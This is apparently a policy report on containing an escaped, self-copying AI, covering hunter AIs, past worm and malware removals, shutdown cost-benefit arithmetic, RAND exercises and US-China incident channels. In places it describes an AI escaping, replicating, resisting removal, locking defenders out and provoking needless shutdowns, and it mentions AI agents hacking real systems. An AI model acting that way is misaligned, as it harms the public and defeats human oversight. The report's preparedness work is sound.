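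The vermin would have to break into machines, adapt themselves to each new one and keep the AI from removing them. Vermeer assumes they could break in, because an AI dangerous enough to justify using them would also have that ability, so the technology would already exist. It is much less clear that they could resist removal by a more intelligent AI.

How much AIs built to remove the escaped AI would slow it depends on which computing resources they took. Using half of a machine's processing time would only slow a copy of the escaped AI to about half speed, but filling the fast memory that holds its weights would prevent the copy from running. The removal AIs might help most on machines the escaped AI had not yet reached, since its growth depends on finding free ones.

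But the vermin would make a hospital's server as useless to the hospital as to the AI. Ideally they would have a kill switch, a built-in way to halt or delete them after the crisis. Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the AI might find the switch and use it. Going without one may be tolerable if the alternative is extinction, but in any lesser emergency it would be reckless to release a program that fills the world's computers and cannot be recalled.

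### Hunting down the copies

"Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the escaped AI and delete them. It is the only one of Vermeer's options that aims to eradicate the escaped AI without wrecking the machines. To work, it would have to get into the same systems as the escaped AI, defeat an opponent that adapts, and stay under human control.

Vermeer doubts that one system could do all of this. If people had to approve each step, the escaped AI could move or change while the hunter waited. If the hunter could choose its own targets, copy itself and rewrite its methods, it would have most of the abilities that made the escaped AI dangerous, and a mistake in its goals could create a second escaped AI. The July 2026 incident makes this worry more concrete, because a hunter would need roughly the setup OpenAI gave those agents, with hacking skills and fewer safeguards.

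However, the defenders could have far more computing power. An escaped AI would have to rely on stolen or rented machines, while governments and AI companies could give the hunter whole data centers. The Colossus 2 site alone could power about 600,000 chips, more than 400 times as many as the 640 copies in the earlier example would need. The defenders could run many more agents, let them think for longer and perhaps use a better model. Vermeer thinks this might make up for the limits that keep the hunter under control, provided that more computing power makes an AI more capable.

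Having more chips than the escaped AI would probably help an AI built to remove it, especially early on, before the escaped AI had taken over any large data centers. But the hunter would have to find every copy, because the escaped AI needs only one to survive. Extra chips would not help the hunter reach a copy on a drive in a drawer, or on a machine whose security flaws the escaped AI had already fixed to keep others out.

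Mistakes could also be a serious problem. If the hunter checked 10 million machines, 640 of which were running the escaped AI, and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, it would wipe about 10,000 machines by mistake, or nearly 16 for every machine running the escaped AI. If the escaped AI was an open-weight model, the error rate could be much higher, because many companies would be lawfully running the same weights.

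An AI that travels over the internet to remove the escaped AI has to do its work before anyone shuts the internet down. Vermeer suggests using removal tools first, then shutting down the internet to contain what is left, and using HEMP only if everything else fails.

### The Welchia worm

People have already tried fighting one self-copying program with another. On August 11, 2003, the Blaster worm began spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows and infected more than 100,000 computers in a week. On August 18, another worm, Welchia, began entering computers through the same flaw, deleting Blaster and installing Microsoft's fix. Its author had no permission to break into those computers, and doing so was illegal whatever the motive.

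Welchia generated so much traffic searching for new machines that it clogged the networks it was meant to help. It brought web services on 50,000 Navy computers to a near standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster out, so Welchia had no infection to remove there. The Navy was also about to install Microsoft's fix, but was testing it first because earlier fixes had caused problems.

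Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) called this the Navy network's first serious shutdown, although the Navy told Route Fifty that it had never shut the network down. The Department of Veterans Affairs was also hit hard. A month later, Welchia took the State Department's visa screening system down for a few hours (Naraine, 2003, *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*). Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the Navy's trouble the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

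Welchia removed Blaster from some machines, but it came late. The number of computers spreading Blaster started to fall within eight hours of the outbreak, then halved about every 12 hours for several days as owners cleaned their machines or blocked the worm. A year later, Blaster was still active on tens of thousands of local networks.

Welchia was a crude program, and a modern hunter could be built to limit its traffic far more carefully. Welchia's author sensibly programmed it to delete itself at the start of 2004. But that was more than four months after its release, which is a long time for a program that is causing outages, and nobody had a way to call it off sooner.

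### Removing malware with a court's permission

The FBI has had much better results by getting a judge's permission first. It has removed malware from other people's computers several times since 2011, usually without asking each owner.

| Case | Legal basis | What worked | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | Civil court order | Signals from infected US computers fell by almost 90% in under two weeks | The program started again whenever a computer restarted, so the FBI had to keep telling it to stop |
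| Microsoft Exchange servers, 2021 | Search warrant | The FBI removed hidden access points from hundreds of US servers | It did not fix the flaws the hackers had used or look for other malware |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Warrants, with help from other countries | The FBI and its partners took over a botnet of more than 700,000 computers and sent them an uninstaller | The operators stayed free, and Qakbot was back within four months |
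| PlugX, 2024–2025 | Nine warrants, with help from France | The FBI deleted the malware from about 4,250 US computers | It took about five months |

None of these tools copied itself. The FBI sent a fixed command to machines it had already identified as infected, and the command did one narrow job. In the PlugX case, the FBI first tested the command to confirm that it would not affect anything else on the computer. No known FBI removal has caused outages like Welchia's.

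The warrants mostly rest on a 2016 change to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A judge can normally authorize searches only in the judge's own district. The change lets one judge approve remote access to hacked computers across the country if they are in five or more districts. The FBI must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners, but can do so afterwards. Civil liberties groups have objected to the government entering the computers of hacking victims, and the objection would be stronger if an AI that made its own decisions were entering them.

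These rules would be awkward to apply to an escaped AI. The 2016 change applies to investigations of unauthorized damage to computers, and a judge might ask who committed that crime if no person meant the AI to spread. A warrant also has to describe what the government will search or seize, which is difficult if the AI built to remove the escaped one picks its targets as it goes. American warrants do not authorize removals in other countries, so the FBI would need partners there, as it did for Qakbot and PlugX.

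Like the Emotet clean-up, most of these removals worked by sending the malware an order to stop or delete itself. This could work on the small programs that an AI agent leaves behind, but not on a copy of the agent that has its own model and harness.

The precedents suggest a safer design than the one Vermeer describes. The hunter's model could stay in the defenders' data center and never copy itself. It would search for infected machines and prepare a removal for each, and a separate, simpler program would carry out only the removals that the machine's owner or a court had approved. If the hunter misbehaved, its operators could stop it by stopping inference, although OpenAI's experience in July shows that they would have to be watching closely. Waiting for approvals would slow the hunter, so it would work better against an AI that doubles in days than against one that doubles in hours. Judges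 could shorten the wait by approving whole categories of machines at once, and cloud companies could consent in advance for the machines they own.

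## Who decides, and what countries must agree in advance

Almost every measure beyond the developer's own controls needs approval from a judge, an official or a company's executives, who usually have to decide before anyone is sure what is happening. The AI may spread too far to stop if they wait for proof, but acting on a false alarm may disrupt hospitals and banks.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

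Let p be the probability that the threat is real and catastrophic, L the loss if it is, e the fraction of that loss an action would prevent, and C the action's cost, which people pay even if the alarm is false. Acting pays when

p × e × L > C

or, put another way, when p is greater than C / (e × L).

Suppose officials are considering a worldwide internet shutdown that would cost $1 trillion, a little less than the two-week shutdown in the earlier example. The catastrophe they hope to prevent would cost $100 trillion, or nine to ten months of world output. If the shutdown would prevent a tenth of that loss, it is worth its cost when the probability of the catastrophe exceeds 10%. If it would prevent half, the threshold drops to 2%. Preparation that makes a shutdown more effective therefore matters as much as better evidence about the threat.

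The threshold is far lower for small measures. Isolating one data center might cost $100 million. If nearly all the known copies were there, giving the measure a 30% chance of ending the emergency, it would be justified at a probability of about 1 in 300,000. Officials should therefore be willing to do it on a fairly weak suspicion.

Officials can also wait and investigate. Suppose p is 5%, and an investigation would settle the question in three days, but e would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in that time as the AI spread. Acting at once is worth $1.5 trillion on average (5% of $50 trillion, minus the cost of the shutdown). Waiting is worth only $0.45 trillion, because officials would avoid paying for a false alarm but a late shutdown would save much less. If the AI spread slowly and e fell only to 0.4, waiting would be the better choice, at $1.95 trillion.

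The formula leaves out some of the hardest parts of the decision. The catastrophe and the shutdown could both kill people, probably different people, and a dollar total doesn't show that. Some losses are also irreversible. If L includes human extinction, no value for it is obviously right, and a large enough value would justify a worldwide shutdown on almost any rumor. If L were a thousand times higher and e were 0.1, the threshold would be 0.01%, and nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely.

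The formula also doesn't account for manipulated evidence. An attacker who knew that officials would act at 2% would only have to fake enough evidence to reach that threshold. A capable AI might also provoke a needless shutdown to cut defenders off from their monitoring tools or to make people ignore the next alarm.

False alarms would be common even without deception. At a threshold of 2%, 49 of every 50 shutdowns would be unnecessary. Fifty shutdowns would cost $50 trillion and prevent that much damage on average, but no government could get the public to accept a second shutdown after a false alarm. RAND (2026) says damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, so officials may often face smaller versions of this decision. This is another reason to start with measures that cost little if the alarm is false.

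### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tested how people might make such a decision with almost no preparation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, run four times beginning in spring 2025. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the group of senior officials that advises the president on national security. Current or former government officials, including seven who had served at the senior level, filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest.

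In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are occurring abroad, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

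The players' choices in the first turn depended mostly on whom they blamed:

| Suspected source | Response the players favored | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

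They thought these responses were mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilize forces near Taiwan while asking Beijing to help it search Chinese networks. A wrong guess would waste time and could turn the most useful partner into an opponent.

The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They settled on strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted to shut down the riskiest systems, but in all four runs they questioned whether the government could do this on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or which infrastructure to unplug first. Some thought shutdown switches would have to be physically built into machines, since an attacker could compromise anything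 else.

In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack, with options ranging from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Many players doubted that any response could work by then because the agents had spread so widely. Two groups also discussed what to tell the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

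The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack than of what they would do, because analysts filled most of the seats and one run included only one current or former official. RAND also made the second turn easier than a real incident by confirming to the players that an AI was responsible. In July 2026, Hugging Face could not tell for days whose model had attacked it.

RAND has since run other exercises in the series, including ten in which 119 participants responded to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

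### Who detects, declares and acts

In July 2025, before those results came out, RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The paper recommends that governments strengthen the security around model weights and the techniques used to build models. It also recommends that governments and developers encourage a culture of safety and make systems secure by design. These measures would help mainly by making an escape less likely.

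Once something has gone wrong, people have to detect it, declare an emergency, and carry out the response. Different people are best placed to do each of these.

Detection will mostly fall to companies. RAND's players noted that the government can see little of what an AI is doing unless the owners of the affected networks share information. Those owners may see only what looks like an ordinary intrusion, while the developer may not know that its model has escaped. A reporting rule has to quickly combine information from both. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights. A population of copies that doubled every 12 hours would grow about a thousandfold in that time. California's proposed limit of 48 hours would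 allow a 16-fold increase.

Declaring an emergency is harder because it requires an agreed definition. One starting point is *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which grades loss of control by severity and duration, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict". Officials could attach a set of permitted measures to each grade, so that a company could isolate its own servers without asking anyone, while cutting off a region would need a decision by the head of government. This fits the arithmetic above, in which the evidence needed rises from very little for the least disruptive measures to a lot for the most disruptive.

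California's November recommendations and the AI Kill Switch Act both name who would declare an emergency and who would act, but they assume a known company controls the computers running the AI. A plan for an escaped copy would also need phone numbers for cloud companies, electricity suppliers and network operators, and a list of their legal duties.

RAND's players also asked for a way to communicate that didn't depend on ordinary networks, since the AI might have compromised them. They wanted backups for food, finance and health care, and the ability to analyze an AI model quickly. Much of the expertise for that analysis is in private laboratories. The government could arrange in advance to borrow their staff, but should also have outside experts available, because the laboratory that knows the escaped model best may be responsible for its escape.

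### Why one country cannot do it alone

Suppose three-quarters of the 640 copies in the earlier example are in the United States, the rest are in other countries, and American officials remove every copy in the United States overnight. If the remaining 160 copies kept doubling every 12 hours, there would be 640 again within a day. Some could spread back into the United States unless officials had also closed the security flaws that let them in.

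American orders would not reach foreign data centers or networks, so any country with enough suitable chips could end up hosting the escaped AI, whether or not its government intended to. If the AI was an open-weight model, people abroad could also download it again.

A shutdown could also look like an attack. If the United States suddenly cut its international cables, moved its military communications to backup systems and stopped answering ordinary messages, foreign governments might conclude that it was preparing for war. An AI built to hunt down copies of an escaped AI would break into foreign computers, which would look like espionage or sabotage to the countries affected.

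An escaped AI could cause the same confusion without any shutdown. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that AI agents in its sensitive infrastructure were not a deliberate attack. The hacks by OpenAI's agents, which included a break-in at an Australian government data portal, make this a practical question. A similar break-in at a Chinese power company would be much harder to explain, because China, unlike Australia, is not an American ally.

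### The US-China channel for AI incidents

RAND's players wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis, and the two governments have since agreed to create one. Their previous official talks on AI were in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, they agreed to resume the talks, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026).

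The channel came out of President Xi's visit to Washington in September. On September 25, the White House announced a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026); the quoted wording is from the reprint in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day in nearly the same words but kept the term AI, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

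The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement is trivial, but it suggests that defining an "incident" may take a lot of work.

News reports often call the channel a hotline. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said that either country should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. Before the summit, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported a broader idea, which could have included warnings about a rogue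 AI detected anywhere in the world.

The difference matters for open-weight models. If a Chinese open-weight model escaped from an American company's servers and spread through Brazil, each government could argue that another should send the warning. Requiring countries to report any escaped AI they detect would be simpler.

UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that in November, Bessent described the broader aims as preventing misunderstandings and exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met again that month in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement mentioned it. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two governments scheduled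 the next round of AI talks for November 27, with Vice Premier He Lifeng leading the Chinese side.

### What the channel would have to carry

The United States and China already had a leaders' hotline, a defense telephone link and contacts through their embassies. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations written before the agreement, argues that these fall short in speed, technical expertise, protocols and resilience. Resilience matters because a channel that runs over the public internet would fail during an internet shutdown, when one government would need it to explain the shutdown to the other.

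A working line is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry refused a call from the US defense secretary. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries also promised in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, which may help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test messages and reports of minor incidents would be an easy way to build that habit.

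The attacked government may not believe even a prompt answer, because a government that had launched an attack could also blame a rogue AI. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that China attacked deliberately. They expect China to deny it every time if innocent, and nine times out of ten if guilty. A denial would then lower their estimate only from 50% to about 47%.

Evidence that is hard to fake would lower the probability of guilt much more. If an innocent government could always supply convincing logs, and a guilty one could forge them only one time in ten, the probability would fall to about 9%. The people at each end therefore need to be able to send and judge technical evidence. They would also have to agree in peacetime on what they could share, since detailed logs may reveal how a company's models work or how a government monitors its networks.

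MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want each delegation to the talks to include both senior officials and technical experts, partly because the 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that unless each government's agencies can test models, define thresholds and authorize a response, approval from the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

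### Agreeing on the ability to shut down

A warning doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Proposals for international cooperation differ mostly in how much each country would have to do and reveal.

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend starting with a modest exchange of good technical practice on shared risks, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, without formal negotiations. They would keep export controls and open-source policy out of the talks, which makes agreement easier but also leaves out the open-weight models that would be hardest to stop.

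A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a model for a stronger commitment. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to disable or destroy it. A similar agreement on AI could require each government to stop escaped copies on its own territory, whoever built the model, and to give notice before cutting international connections. No country would have to give another's officials access to its computers.

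The most ambitious proposal is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of SB 1047's threshold. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would track chips and check what they were used for. People could keep using existing models.

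The agreement MIRI proposes is mainly meant to prevent the development of a superintelligence, but it would also help in an emergency. Governments would know where nearly all the large clusters were and could order them to stop, but they would miss the small ones. If each copy of an escaped AI needed two chips like the H100, a cluster just within the 16-chip limit could run eight copies, and 80 such clusters could run 640. The agreement would be much more effective against an AI too large to run on 16 chips.

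| Proposal | What each country would do | Help against an escaped AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange | Share testing and security methods | Experts would already know one another | No duties in an emergency |
| Incident channel | Warn the other side | Fewer misunderstandings, faster identification | No duty to act on a warning |
| Duty to stop copies at home | Shut down escaped copies on its own territory | Fewer foreign refuges | Hard for others to check |
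| MIRI's draft agreement | Limit training and monitor large groups of chips | A list of places to shut down | Very little political support |

MIRI accepts that the political will for its agreement doesn't yet exist. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Tom's Hardware reports that China has suggested slowing AI development could be a way to hold back Chinese companies. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

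Mistrust is a weaker objection to the smaller proposals. The 1971 agreement worked between enemies because neither side wanted an accident to start a war, and neither Washington nor Beijing gains from an AI that obeys no one. But a government that found a powerful escaped AI might want to keep a copy. RAND's players wanted to capture copies for study, so a rival would have good reason to suspect that government of wanting to do the same.

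Such a copy would be very hard to find. Other countries could see whether attacks from a country's networks had stopped, but they couldn't detect a file on a disconnected drive. Inspectors might find it if a government let them into its most secret facilities, but governments are unlikely to allow that. A more realistic rule would let each country keep a declared copy for research, offline and under guard. This would not catch a government determined to cheat, but it would give honest ones a lawful way to study the AI.

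A government might also abuse an agreement by falsely reporting an escaped AI in a rival's best data center, hoping the rival would shut the center down or let in spies posing as inspectors. The accused country should therefore check the evidence and decide for itself, and a request should name particular machines instead of a whole site or network. In the running example, the AI would quadruple during a day of checking, so the country would be wise to isolate those machines while it checks. Isolating them would cause very little disruption if the report turned out to be false.
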